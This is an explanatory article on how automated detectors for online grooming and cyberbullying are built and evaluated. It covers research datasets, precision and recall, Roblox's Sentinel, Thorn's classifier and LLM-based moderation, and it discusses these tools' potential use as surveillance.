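# Automated detection of online grooming and cyberbullying in text, and its use as surveillance

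## What are grooming and cyberbullying, and what does a detector look for?

In grooming, an adult wins a child's trust in order to sexually abuse them. Cyberbullying is intentional and usually repeated online aggression against someone who cannot easily defend themselves. Automated detectors search chats, comments or posts for either and flag the ones a person should review.

Platforms run detectors on their own services, using software they either write themselves or buy from vendors, who also sell monitoring tools to schools. When a platform suspects child exploitation, it reports the case to a clearing house, which in the United States is the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC passes the report to police. Police officers also take part in chats as decoys, meaning adults who pose as children to expose offenders.

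### Grooming

Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of grooming, as Winters, Kaylor and Jeglic (2021) noted in *Toward a Universal Definition of Child Sexual Grooming*. Detection research often uses the 2002 definition by the legal scholar Alisdair Gillespie, in which a would-be abuser befriends a child in "an attempt to gain the child's confidence and trust" so that the child will "acquiesce to abusive activity". In *Sexual grooming of children*, Craven, Brown and Gilchrist (2006) preferred this definition to two others, both of which used the term "paedophiles", a clinical diagnosis that fits only some of the people who groom children.

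Gillespie's definition of grooming depends on purpose, which is hard for a computer program to detect because a chat log doesn't record motive. Craven and colleagues observed that grooming looks much like innocent efforts to broaden a young person's experience, and that the motive may be the only difference.

*A typology of cybersexploitation and online grooming practices* (O'Connell, 2003) gives the best-known account of how grooming proceeds. O'Connell spent about 50 hours in chat rooms for children and teenagers, posing as a child of 8, 10 or 12, and described six phases in a fixed order: friendship, a closer relationship, an assessment of the risk of discovery, exclusivity, sexual talk and a concluding phase. If the order held, software could detect the early phases and warn of the later ones.

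Lorenzo-Dus, Izura and Pérez-Tattam (2016), in *Understanding Grooming Discourse in Computer-Mediated Environments*, analysed 24 chat logs, about 75,000 words, from Perverted-Justice, an American foundation whose volunteers acted as decoys. The foundation published each log once a court had convicted the man. The researchers divided grooming into access (first contact), entrapment, and approach (asking to meet offline). Within entrapment they found four processes that overlap and recur: building false trust, isolating the child, sexual talk, and testing how far the child will comply. Trust-building was the most frequent. Men who did more of it also did more to isolate their targets (a correlation of 0.56) and made more attempts to meet (0.53).

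Groomers build trust largely through small talk, compliments and questions about hobbies. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, note that a keyword list would miss most of the strategies Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues listed. In their made-up example, a message asks a child not to tell their mother about the chats. The message is a warning sign if it comes from an unknown adult, but harmless if it comes from an older sibling planning a surprise present. The gaming platform Roblox (2025) gives another example from its own detector, Sentinel. The question "Where are you from?" resembles the grooming conversations on file, so Sentinel may start gathering more of that user's messages, but one such question is not enough to send to a human reviewer.

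Some offenders are quicker and more explicit than this picture of slow, bland conversation suggests. Powell, Casey and Rouse (2021), in *Online child sexual offenders’ language use in real-time chats*, studied 38 convicted men whose victims were real children, not decoys. Sexual demands were the most common type of move, at 35% of the total. Twenty of the men belonged to a group that raised sex early, sometimes at first contact, and soon moved on. Lorenzo-Dus and colleagues had seen a similar split. The men who relied most on explicit talk did less to build trust and were younger, with a mean age of 27 against 41. Relying on convictions probably skews both samples towards explicit cases, since in some Australian states a written request can itself be the offence and is easy to use as evidence.

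A simple word filter might catch an offender who rushes, but almost every message from a patient one is ordinary, and only the sequence gives cause for concern. The Star's *Roblox rolls out open-source AI system to protect kids from predators* (2025) quotes Matt Kaufman, Roblox's chief safety officer, as saying that filters block profanity well, whereas grooming behaviour emerges "over a very long period of time".

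### Cyberbullying

Research on cyberbullying took its terms from research on school bullying, which defines bullying by three criteria: intent to harm, repetition, and an imbalance of power between bully and victim. The usual definition of cyberbullying keeps all three and adds that the contact is electronic. *A thematic analysis of adolescents’ perceptions of cyberbullying and cyberaggression* (Smith, Rai and colleagues, 2026) starts from this definition.

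A single message rarely proves any of them. For example, "You are the worst player I have ever met" may be a joke between friends or the latest attack in a long campaign, and text lacks the tone of voice that would show the sender's intent. Smith and colleagues report that researchers infer intent from persistence, or ask how a reasonable person would take the message.

By definition, a single message can't contain repetition. Repetition is also less clear online than in a playground, because someone can post something humiliating once and other people can repeat the harm by sharing it. *How Italian Middle School Adolescents Conceptualize and Navigate Cyberbullying* cites evidence that teenagers will count a single act as cyberbullying if it reaches a wide audience.

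Online, the more powerful person may be the one with an anonymous account, more technical skill or a bigger following, and the messages may not show any of these.

People who label messages for research face the same difficulty. *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging* (2025) describes a study of Instagram messages in which annotators saw the ten messages before each one they judged, because many made sense only in light of earlier turns, sarcasm or an ongoing quarrel. Ten messages are enough to recognise a joke, but too few to show a campaign that has gone on for a month.

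Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report in *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media* that many studies treat cyberbullying as offensive content in individual posts. This narrower definition brings it close to hate speech, which attacks people for a characteristic such as religion or ethnicity and can occur in a single post. A program built on data labelled this way detects insults, so it will flag friends who swear at each other and miss a group that politely shuts out one classmate every day.

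Social scientists are hardly more consistent in how they define cyberbullying. Smith and colleagues cite a review in which only 2 of 25 studies of adolescents used all the criteria, and another in which estimates of the share of people cyberbullied over six months ranged from 1.6% to 56.9%, depending partly on the definition. A detector therefore has no settled definition to match, so it reflects whatever the people who wrote its labelling instructions had in mind.

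### From a text to a flag

Detectors for both harms are usually classifiers, programs that score how likely a text is to belong to a category. For example, a public library might want to find the messages in its inbox that report a lost book. Staff label a few thousand old messages "lost book" or "other", and a learning program then adjusts itself until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone* (Hamm and McKeever, 2025) describes the same procedure for grooming, where the labels are typically "predatory" and "non-predatory".

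A new message arrives: "I think I left it on the bus." The classifier gives it 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. The library has set a threshold of 0.70, the score above which the program flags a text, so the message goes to a librarian. "I lost track of time in your lovely new reading room" gets 0.74, presumably because of "lost" and "reading", so the librarian checks it needlessly. "It never turned up after we moved house" gets only 0.45, so nobody sees it.

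Raising the threshold to 0.80 would remove the false alarm, while lowering it to 0.40 would catch the missed message but also flag a good deal of idle chat. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), on voluntary scanning for child sexual abuse, describes the same trade-off and notes that each provider can choose its own balance. The published code for Roblox's *Sentinel* is deliberately designed to catch more. Its documentation presents the program as a way to generate candidates for investigation, with some false alarms as a result.

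Hash matching is a different and simpler technique. A program reduces an image or video to a numerical fingerprint and compares it with a list of fingerprints of known abuse files. *Perceptual hashing technology*, from the British communications regulator Ofcom, distinguishes cryptographic hashing, which finds exact copies, from perceptual hashing, which also finds very similar images. Both require someone to have already identified the file and added it to the list. New conversations aren't on any list, so grooming detection depends on classifiers and is subject to their errors.

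### Counting the errors

Imagine a platform that scans 1,000 conversations, of which 50 are harmful. The classifier flags 100 of them, with these results:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) | 100 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 890 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Four measures come out of the table:

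- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 40 out of 100, or 40%.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that get flagged: 40 out of 50, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that get flagged: 60 out of 950, or about 6.3%.
- The base rate is how common the harmful item is among everything scanned: 50 out of 1,000, or 5%.

The false-positive rate is easily confused with the share of flags that are wrong. Here, the false-positive rate is 6.3% and 60% of flags are wrong, for the same classifier on the same day. The European Commission adds to the confusion by listing an error ratio of 0.54% for Google in 2024 under a heading about false positives. Google calculated this by dividing the 10 items that human reviewers did not confirm by the 1,834 that its hash matching had flagged, so it is the share of flags that were wrong, or one minus precision.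 Calculating the false-positive rate would require the number of harmless files scanned, and Google did not report how much it scanned. The figure also does not measure recall.

The invented base rate of 5% is high. In the Instagram study, annotators marked 41 of 7,528 messages as harassment, about 0.5%. Microsoft told the Commission that 0.00027% of the items it processed (about one in 370,000) were child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos of abuse. Precision falls as the base rate falls, even if the classifier stays the same.

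The figures also depend on whether the program scores single posts or whole users. Peersman, Vaassen and colleagues (2012), in *Conversation Level Constraints on Pedophile Detection in Chat Rooms*, used a competition dataset in which 142 of 97,671 users were offenders, mostly men who had talked to decoys. When their classifier judged single posts, it flagged 11,153 of the 15,702 posts by offenders in the test portion and 53,563 posts by other people, a recall of 71% and a precision of 17%. When it judged each user on all of their posts merged into one text, it found 49 of 60 offenders with only 7 false alarms, a precision of 88%. The experiment is old and its data make detection look easier than it is, but the gap fits the linguists' finding that a groomer's single post seldom differs much from anyone else's.

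### Dual use

Software of this kind is dual-use, meaning the same tool can protect people or harm them. To find the few harmful messages, it has to process the innocent ones too. Roblox's users send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day, and its detector, Sentinel, analyzes them in one-minute snapshots. In the first half of 2025, Sentinel helped staff make about 1,200 reports to NCMEC, but nearly everything it processed was children and adults talking about games.

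People choose the labels that determine what a detector looks for, and they can change them. Sentinel holds two collections of examples, one of ordinary chat and one of conversations that moderators removed for endangering children, and measures which of the two a new message resembles more. Its documentation recommends the method for "any rare text classification problem" and includes a worked example on hate speech. Someone who replaced the second collection with complaints about a head teacher, or about a government, would have a detector for those complaints without rewriting the program. Hash matching likewise finds whatever is on its list, so whoever controls the list can choose new targets. In *Detecting intimate image abuse* (2026), the regulator Ofcom recommended it for finding intimate images that people share without consent, a new target that few would object to.

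## How is a grooming detector built?

The designer of a grooming detector must first choose whether the program will score a message, a conversation, a user, or a user's activity over several weeks. That choice limits which offenders the program can find.

Scoring single messages is quickest, and it lets a platform block a message before it arrives. It catches explicit demands but misses patient offenders. Scoring whole conversations can reflect how a chat develops, but it may miss an adult who sends the same friendly opening to dozens of children and gets no further with most of them. Scoring users on everything they have written can pick up that pattern. In the competition data that Peersman and colleagues used, the busiest offender wrote in 182 conversations, but a fifth of the offenders appeared in only one, so a user score added nothing for them. Following a user for weeks gives the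 program the most evidence, but it requires the platform to keep everyone's messages, or at least the scores, because nobody knows in advance whose record will matter.

### The 2012 competition

Most research on grooming detection uses data from one competition, PAN's *Sexual Predator Identification 2012* (2012), part of a series of contests in the forensic analysis of text. Entrants had to name the offenders among all the users, and then pick out the lines that best showed what those offenders were doing. This was harder than the task the researcher Nick Pendar had worked on in 2007, when he trained a program to tell offenders from decoys in the Perverted-Justice logs. Every chat in those logs contains an offender, whereas a platform has to find a few offenders among many users.

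The training set held 66,914 conversations among 97,671 users, 142 of them predators. The test set held about 155,000 conversations among 218,702 users, 254 of them predators. According to Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021) in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, the predators were the men in the Perverted-Justice logs. These men were all talking to decoys, so a good score is limited evidence of how well a program would work on conversations with real children. The other chats came from Internet Relay Chat, an old network of chat rooms, and Omegle, a site that paired strangers at random. They included sexual chats between consenting adults, so a program could not succeed just by looking for sexual words. The organisers cut a chat wherever it paused for more than 25 minutes and left out pieces longer than 150 messages.

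Sixteen teams entered. The winners, from two Mexican institutions, used one classifier to pick out suspicious conversations and another to decide which person in each was the offender. Splitting the task helps mostly because offenders are rare. About one in 860 users in the test set was an offender, and classifiers perform poorly on a category that rare. In a suspicious conversation between two people, each person has about a one in two chance of being the offender.

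Both classifiers used a "bag of words", a list of the words in a text that ignores their order. The winners' list had 117,015 entries, including punctuation and misspellings. Before any of this, they removed conversations with only one participant, with fewer than six messages per person, or with long strings of unreadable characters. *Sexual predator detection in chats with chained classifiers* (Escalante, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2013), by members of the same team, reports that these rules cut the test set from 155,129 conversations to 15,330 but also removed 32 of the 254 offenders, so the classifiers could not find them.

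It is hard to tell the offender from the target. Peersman and colleagues found that their program sometimes flagged both people in a chat, probably because the decoys had picked up some of the offender's vocabulary. They added a rule that only one person per conversation could be the offender, which cut false alarms from 10 to 3 during development. Preuß, Bayha and colleagues, in *Automatically Identifying Online Grooming Chats Using CNN-based Feature Extraction*, used software to rate the emotional tone of the same data. It rated 66% of the conversations with an offender as positive, against 38% of the others, but the offenders were no more positive than the people they were talking to. To separate the two, researchers have turned to behaviour, such as who starts the conversation, how quickly each person replies and how many questions they ask. Cardei and Rebedea (2017), in *Detecting sexual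 predators in chats using behavioral features and imbalanced learning*, refined the two-stage method in this way and reported better results than any earlier system.

### Scoring the competition

The organisers ranked the entries by a measure called F-beta, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (β² × precision + recall)

The formula is a weighted harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a low value of either lowers the score sharply. β sets the weights. At β = 1, precision and recall count equally. At β = 0.5, precision has 80% of the weight and recall 20%. At β = 3, precision has 10% and recall 90%.

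PAN used β = 0.5 to score the naming of offenders. The winning entry had a precision of 98.0% and a recall of 78.7%, for an F0.5 of 0.9346. That works out at 204 names, 200 of them correct, and 54 offenders missed. If its precision and recall had been swapped, so that it found nearly every offender but about one name in five was wrong, it would have scored only 0.82.

The organisers chose F0.5 to save police time, because an officer has to check every name. Peersman and colleagues thought this was a mistake. One version of their program had a precision of 38%, but it reduced more than 32,000 users to a list of 149 and missed only 4 of the 60 offenders. They argued that an officer can read 149 records but cannot find an offender whom the program has already discarded. Their argument is persuasive if the list stays that short and mistakenly checking an innocent person does little harm, but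 it is weaker on a platform with a hundred million users.

The choice of β can also change which system scores higher. Preuß and colleagues used a neural network that learns which short phrases matter. It correctly identified 213 offenders and wrongly flagged 70 other people. Its F0.5 of 0.79 was lower than the 2012 winner's, but its F2 was higher (0.92 against 0.82). However, they calculated recall over only 218 of the 254 offenders in the full test set. Counting all 254 would lower their F2 to about 0.82, level with the winner.

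The entries did much worse on the other task, finding the incriminating lines. The organisers wanted as much evidence as possible, so they used β = 3. The best F3 was 0.476, and the team that was best at naming offenders scored only 0.0002. The winning team on this task returned every line written by anyone it had flagged. That captured 89% of the relevant lines, but only about one returned line in eleven was relevant. Peersman and colleagues searched for words linked to known stages of grooming. Their precision was 36%, about four times the winner's, but their recall was 26% and their F3 only 0.27.

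One reason for the low scores is that the organisers supplied no labelled lines to train on. Preuß and colleagues later labelled the training lines by hand and raised the best F3 to 0.67, with a precision of 47% and a recall of 70%. While labelling, they noticed that the same message could be relevant in one conversation but not in another. "Playing", for example, may refer to sport or be a euphemism. Their annotators had judged each message without seeing the ones before it.

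The gap between the two tasks matters in practice because a program that names a suspect without showing the supporting lines leaves a reviewer to read the entire record.

### Raising the alarm in time

The competition tested whether a program could recognise grooming in chats that were already over. That is useful to a prosecutor, but a platform wants to step in during the conversation.

Escalante and colleagues found a hint that this was possible. They split each user's messages into three equal parts and trained a classifier on each. The classifier for the opening third scored an F1 of 73%, against 65% for one trained on the whole text. They concluded that offenders begin conversations differently from other people. But the offenders and the ordinary users came from different websites, so their openings may have differed because of the site rather than the person's motive.

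Vogt and colleagues defined early detection as a separate task. Their program rechecks a chat after every new message and either raises an alarm or waits. It never declares a chat safe while more messages may come, because a chat that starts innocently can still turn into grooming. The program therefore monitors even a harmless friendship until it ends, a consequence they don't dwell on.

The program has two tiers. The lower tier uses a version of BERT, a language model that represents each word based on the words around it, to classify the latest 50 messages as grooming or not. The upper tier raises an alarm when enough of the last ten classifications are positive, so that one odd passage does not trigger it. Vogt and colleagues call the required number "skepticism" and set it to 5 in their main tests. As they raised it from 1 to 10, precision rose, while recall and speed fell.

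To compare systems they needed a price for delay. They defined a penalty for an alarm that comes after *l* messages:

penalty(*l*) = −1 + 2 ÷ (1 + e^(−p(*l* − 1)))

The penalty is 0 for an alarm at the first message and approaches 1 as the delay grows, at a rate set by the constant p. Vogt and colleagues set p at about 0.0123, which makes the penalty 0.5 at message 90. By roughly that point, a typical offender in their labelled chats had sent 20 grooming messages. An alarm at message 18 has a penalty of about 0.10. They then subtracted the median penalty over the offenders caught from 1 to get a "speed", and multiplied the F1 score by this speed.

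The best model built by Vogt and colleagues raised its alarm after a median of 18 messages, in chats that averaged about 2,000. They measured this speed on complete chats, which they had only for offenders. They measured accuracy on short fragments of both offenders' and ordinary users' chats, where the model had a precision of 82% and a recall of 96%. They wrote that they did not consider their models ready for real use.

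An, Ryu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization*, retested the method under harsher conditions, with 69 grooming chats among 11,733 ordinary ones. They also counted an alarm as correct only if it came at a message human annotators had marked as risky. Vogt's best model caught every offender, but its precision was 4.7%. Nearly half of its alarms in the grooming chats came at messages the annotators had not linked to grooming.

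An and colleagues trained a model message by message, and then by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards and penalties. The model gained points for raising an alarm at a risky message, with more points for earlier alarms, and lost the same amount for raising one at a harmless message. It gained one point for staying silent to the end of an ordinary chat and lost one for staying silent through a grooming chat. It raised alarms later than Vogt's model and reached a precision of 47.5% with a recall of 98.3%.

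Some of this improvement comes from the stricter definition of a correct alarm. When An and colleagues counted any alarm in a grooming chat as correct, the precision of Vogt's model rose to 21.5% and that of their own model to 54.8%. A moderator who wants to find the offender may not care which message set off the alarm. But an alarm at an innocuous greeting gives the moderator nothing to act on and suggests the program is responding to something other than grooming.

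A more serious problem with the test is that the grooming chats averaged 2,050 messages and the ordinary chats 36. A program that checks after each message therefore had about 57 times as many chances to raise an alarm in a grooming chat, which inflates its recall. The test also understates false alarms, because real friends exchange thousands of messages too.

### Roblox Sentinel

Sentinel, the detector that Roblox has run since late 2024 and released as open-source software in August 2025, scores users on their recent messages. Roblox built it to cope with a shortage of examples, since confirmed grooming conversations are rare even on a platform with more than 100 million daily users. It works as follows:

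1. Sentinel converts each message in its one-minute snapshots of chat into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Messages with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they share no words.
2. It compares each embedding with its two collections of examples, which Roblox calls indexes. The harmful index has only 13,000 examples. The ordinary index comes from users with a long, clean record on Roblox, so that the program does not mistake the slang of the games for something suspicious.
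3. Each message gets a score according to which index it resembles more. Messages that resemble neither in particular score 0.
4. Sentinel combines a user's recent scores into a single figure, and flags the user if that figure suggests a pattern.
5. Analysts, many of them former CIA or FBI agents, investigate the flagged users. Roblox uses their decisions to update the indexes.

To measure resemblance in the second step, Sentinel uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. The message score is, in essence, the similarity to the harmful examples divided by the similarity to the ordinary ones. If a message has a similarity of 0.6 to the harmful examples and 0.4 to the ordinary ones, the ratio is 1.5. The program works with the logarithm of the ratio, here about 0.41, so that a message equally close to both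 indexes comes out at 0. The Roblox documentation treats scores above 0.1 as leaning towards the harmful side. (Anyone reading both should know that the company's announcement calls the harmful index "negative" and the code calls it "positive".)

In the fourth step, Sentinel by default measures the skewness of the scores, meaning how lopsided they are. Skewness is high when most scores are near zero and a few are far above them. An average would not work well, because a few worrying messages disappear among hundreds of ordinary ones, and counting the worrying messages would penalise people who chat a lot. The usual formula for skewness, given in the documentation of the scientific software library SciPy, divides the average cubed difference from the mean by the average squared difference raised to the power 1.5.

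Take three invented users with ten messages each, ten being the minimum in Sentinel's default setting:

| User | Message scores | Average | Skewness | Mean of top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | eight at 0, one at 0.4, one at 0.6 | 0.10 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| B | five at 0, five at 0.2 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| C | nine at 0, one at 0.2 | 0.02 | 2.67 | 0.07 |

User A mostly talks about games but has sent two messages that closely resemble known grooming. User B asks a lot of new players where they are from. Their averages are identical, and only skewness separates them. Skewness also doesn't depend on how many messages a user sends, as intended. If A sent twenty messages in the same proportions, the skewness would still be 1.67.

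Skewness ranks User C, who sent one mildly odd message among ten, above User A, who sent two serious ones. C's skewness would be exactly 2.67 whether that message scored 0.2 or 0.9, because the formula measures the shape of the scores and not their size. Since Roblox does not send a user to human review over one message, the live system presumably adds some other condition. The second version of the software offers alternatives to skewness, among them the mean of a user's three highest scores, which puts A first and C last. But someone who sends thousands of messages will probably produce three high scores by chance, and Roblox still recommends skewness where users differ widely in how much they write.

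Version 2 also shows reviewers which stored examples a flagged message resembled. ROOST, which publishes open-source safety tools and now distributes Sentinel, worked with Roblox on this change. It makes flags easier to check, so an analyst can quickly dismiss a child's homework question that matched an example only in its wording. Sentinel does not come with Roblox's 13,000 conversations, so platforms that adopt it have to fill the two indexes with their own examples.

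According to Roblox, Sentinel's early detection accounted for 35% of the cases the company detected in the first half of 2025. PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST* gives the company's figure for the year to 7 August 2026 as nearly 70%. These are shares of the cases Roblox found, so they cannot show how much grooming it missed. The share could have risen because Sentinel improved, users reported less, or Roblox relied on Sentinel more. Analysts' feedback has a similar limit because it covers only the users Sentinel flagged. An offender it overlooked can enter the harmful index only if moderators learn of the case another way, such as through a child's report.

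### Ready-made classifiers

Few companies have as much chat data or as many engineers as Roblox. Vogt and colleagues mention that Microsoft has run grooming detection on Xbox Live and Skype and licensed the software to other services for free, but they knew of no published details of its performance.

*Introducing Safer Predict* (2025) describes a commercial product from Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse. Safer Predict includes an image classifier for new CSAM and a text classifier, to which Thorn added a "grooming" label in November 2025. The program gives each message the label and a confidence score, and the customer decides whether to use them to rank conversations, flag them or send them to a reviewer. Thorn trained the text models on real conversations, which it says contain discussion of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images), trade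 in CSAM, requests for a minor's sexual images, talk by minors about such images, and talk of abusing children offline. Because these messages are all explicit, a model trained mainly on them would probably be better at detecting offenders who rush than those who spend weeks on small talk, though Thorn says that the label can also pick up early-stage grooming.

Another gap is that nearly all the public data and most of the tools are in English. The Tech Coalition's *Breaking language barriers in online safety* describes an attempt by an alliance of technology companies to fill this gap. The alliance labelled more than 4 million lines and 50,000 conversations in English, and a member company then translated them into Korean with its own software. The resulting classifier looks for signs such as sexual topics or statements that reveal an adult is talking to a minor. The Tech Coalition says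 the classifier has performed well on both short and long conversations in early internal tests, but gives no figures.

Translation is a reasonable shortcut when thousands of Korean grooming chats aren't available to share. But the translated chats still reflect what English-speaking offenders say, in whatever style the translation software produces. For example, Korean speakers show relative age and closeness through their choice of verb endings, which have no equivalent in the English originals. The Tech Coalition itself lists cultural nuance among the difficulties.

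### Large language models as detectors

All these detectors learn from labelled examples, which are scarce, disturbing to collect and in many countries illegal to hold. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can avoid the need for them. A platform can give the model a written policy and a conversation, and ask whether the conversation breaks the policy and why. The platform can then change what the detector looks for by editing the policy, without retraining the model.

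Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, survey how platforms and researchers use these models against online abuse in general. They divide the work into four stages: producing labels and other training material, detection, review and appeals, and auditing. For grooming, the first stage may be as useful as detection, because people have less to read when a model drafts the labels. Every stage still has problems with cost, delay, fairness and deliberate evasion.

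Running a large model over every message, with enough earlier conversation to make sense of it, would be too slow and expensive for a large platform. Roblox, for example, handles 6.1 billion messages a day, or about 70,000 a second. ROOST describes platforms combining models instead. A platform can pair a model that reasons about a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, with smaller and cheaper classifiers. If the classifiers run first, they filter out most conversations and the larger model judges the rest more carefully, as in the design that won in 2012. As in that design, any conversation the filter wrongly removes never reaches the more careful model.

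Specialised classifiers can work alongside these. Roblox has one that looks for requests for personal information as well as the information itself, so it can flag a question about which school someone attends. Small language models trained to label text as safe or unsafe are another option. Sabadin and colleagues used two versions of one such model, Qwen3Guard, with 0.6 billion and 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The smaller version can run on modest hardware.

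Kath and colleagues also list determinism as an open problem. A conventional classifier gives the same text the same score every time, whereas a language model may flag a conversation on one run and not on the next. That is tolerable if the program only ranks cases for a human reviewer. It is much harder to defend if a flag leads to a closed account or a report to the police, especially if the platform uses the same model to help decide the appeal.

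## How is a cyberbullying detector built, and how well does it work?

Like grooming detectors, cyberbullying detectors learn from labelled examples. Most of the examples are single posts, so most of the detectors can recognise insults but not a campaign of bullying.

Researchers use single posts mainly because they can get them. Emmery, Verhoeven and colleagues (2019), in *Current Limitations in Cyberbullying Detection*, point out that most bullying takes place in private conversations, which outsiders can't study. Bullying is rare among public posts, so researchers often search for it with lists of swear words. According to *Session-based Cyberbullying Detection in Social Media* (2022), this misses bullying that contains no swearing. It also brings in a lot of rudeness that isn't bullying. For *Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* (2020), researchers used a program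 to pick out offensive tweets and then paid people to judge them. A majority of the judges saw cyberbullying in only 0.7% of the tweets.

Emmery and colleagues measured how much detecting bullying overlaps with detecting rudeness. They trained one classifier on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, where the people insulting each other are mostly strangers, and others on bullying datasets. On average, the Wikipedia classifier did better across the bullying datasets than any classifier trained on just one of them, so the bullying classifiers had probably learned little beyond rudeness.

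The same researchers then merged messages from two question-and-answer sites into longer texts, so that a classifier could learn from several messages at once. Swear words fell from 42% to 11% of the 500 features that most influenced the classifiers for those sites, and phrases about dating, girlfriends and "you" replaced them.

### Judging a comment and judging a thread

Post-level detection scores each comment separately. Session-level detection scores a post together with the comments under it, and may also identify each participant's role.

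Mia posts a drawing she has entered in a school competition. Jonas comments that she is "so talented". Priya repeats the phrase and adds a laughing emoji, and Jonas suggests that someone save the drawing "for the collection". Mia tells him to shut up and calls him an idiot. Tom tells Jonas and Priya that they are pathetic and should leave her alone. Jonas replies that he was only being nice and will see her on Monday.

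| Participant | Highest score for one comment | Flagged at a threshold of 0.70? | Role in the whole thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jonas | 0.06 | No | Bully |
| Priya | 0.04 | No | Bully's supporter |
| Mia | 0.86 | Yes | Target |
| Tom | 0.78 | Yes | Defender |

The post-level program flags the target and her defender but misses the two people mocking her. Emmery and colleagues illustrate this problem with an invented thread in which the victim's angry reply could pass for bullying if read alone.

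A session-level program has a better chance of classifying Jonas's comment correctly, because Priya's echo, Mia's anger and Tom's intervention are all evidence of what he meant. But the session doesn't show what "the collection" is. Jonas may have left similar comments under nine of Mia's drawings, or the two may be friends who make fun of each other's work every week. A platform would need a record of who comments on whom to find out.

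In *SCCD*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested both approaches on 677 threads, with 38,999 comments in total, from Weibo, a Chinese social network. A language model labelled most of the comments, and people checked samples. Human annotators then judged each thread as a whole and found bullying in 354 of them.

| What the program judged | Program | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single comments | Baidu's commercial text filter | 62.3% | 21.9% |
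| Single comments | COLDETECTOR, a detector of offensive language | 64.0% | 39.0% |
| Single comments | RoBERTa, after training on this data | 73.5% | 65.9% |
| Whole threads | RoBERTa, after training on this data | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| Whole threads | GPT-4o, reading only the original post | 90.4% | 64.5% |
| Whole threads | GPT-4o, reading the post and random comments | 92.0% | 78.6% |
| Whole threads | GPT-4o, reading the post and its five most-liked comments | 91.4% | 89.0% |

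(RoBERTa is a refined version of BERT, the language model behind one of the grooming detectors above.)

Baidu's filter judged 76.7% of the comments correctly, but it missed more than three quarters of the bullying ones. A program that never flagged anything would have been right about 75% of the time, because only a quarter of the comments were bullying. Recall and precision for the bullying category are therefore better measures for comparing detectors than overall accuracy.

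The thread-level results look much better, partly because half of the threads were bullying, which made high precision easier to achieve. GPT-4o also found nearly two thirds of the bullying threads without reading any comments. Yang and colleagues had gathered many of their threads by searching for words about region, race, gender and sexuality, so the model may have guessed from a post's subject that abuse would follow. Such a guess could help a moderator decide which threads to watch, but it isn't evidence that anyone in them has done anything wrong.

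The labels also only partly fit the definition of bullying. The annotators counted a thread as bullying once it contained enough bullying comments, so the labels capture a crowd attacking someone in one thread but miss one person following another from thread to thread. About 40% of the bullying comments also attacked a group rather than an individual.

### Moving a detector to another platform

Some published scores are very high. The detector in *A hierarchical multimodal transformer fusion network for cyberbullying detection across social media platforms* reached an accuracy of 97.6% and an F1 of 96.6%. But such scores usually come from tests on data much like the training data, and a platform that installs the detector will have different users, slang and quarrels.

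The size of the test matters too. Emmery and colleagues listed the best results on 14 datasets. The highest F1, 0.92, came from three collections with only 42, 60 and 65 positive examples. On the largest, about 90,000 messages from the question site Ask.fm, the best F1 was 0.465.

Emmery and colleagues then trained a simple word-based classifier on each dataset and tested it on the others. Even the best classifiers' F1 scores fell by 0.1 to 0.2, a drop of 15% to 30%, when tested on datasets they weren't trained on. Of the 5,000 features most strongly associated with bullying in training, only 3% appeared in every test set. Training on all the datasets combined gave the best results on average. More elaborate neural networks, which earlier papers had presented as the state of the art, mostly did worse than the simple classifier when the researchers reran them.

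Newer models still have this problem. Ren, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Platform Chinese Offensive Comment Detection via Dual-Threshold Hard Example Mining*, trained RoBERTa on COLD, a public dataset of offensive Chinese comments, and tested it on 500 comments from each of four platforms. They were detecting offensive comments in general, which should be easier to recognise than bullying. The last column gives the results after some extra training.

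| Test comments | Recall | F1 | F1 after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLD's own test set | 0.88 | 0.79 | – |
| Zhihu | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Tieba | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Weibo | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Xiaohongshu | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

COLD already contains comments from Weibo, so the change of platform alone can't explain the drop in performance there. Ren and colleagues suggest that it comes from differences in when the data was collected, its topics and how researchers cleaned it. A detector can therefore become outdated even on the platform it was trained on.

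Most of the misses were insults without rude words, such as sarcasm and metaphor. On Xiaohongshu, the model missed 144 of 168 offensive comments. Ren and colleagues checked 192 cases where the model and the human label disagreed. They judged the model wrong in 59% of them and the label wrong in 18%, and found 22% ambiguous.

For the extra training, the researchers picked 320 comments that the model had got wrong. Over five runs, this raised the average F1 across the platforms from 0.44 to 0.54, while training on 320 comments picked at random lowered it to 0.37, probably because the model fitted the quirks of a small sample and lost some of its earlier training. So a platform can adapt a detector with little extra data, but only if people keep finding and labelling its mistakes. On Weibo, the retrained model caught more offensive comments, but its precision fell from 59% to 47%.

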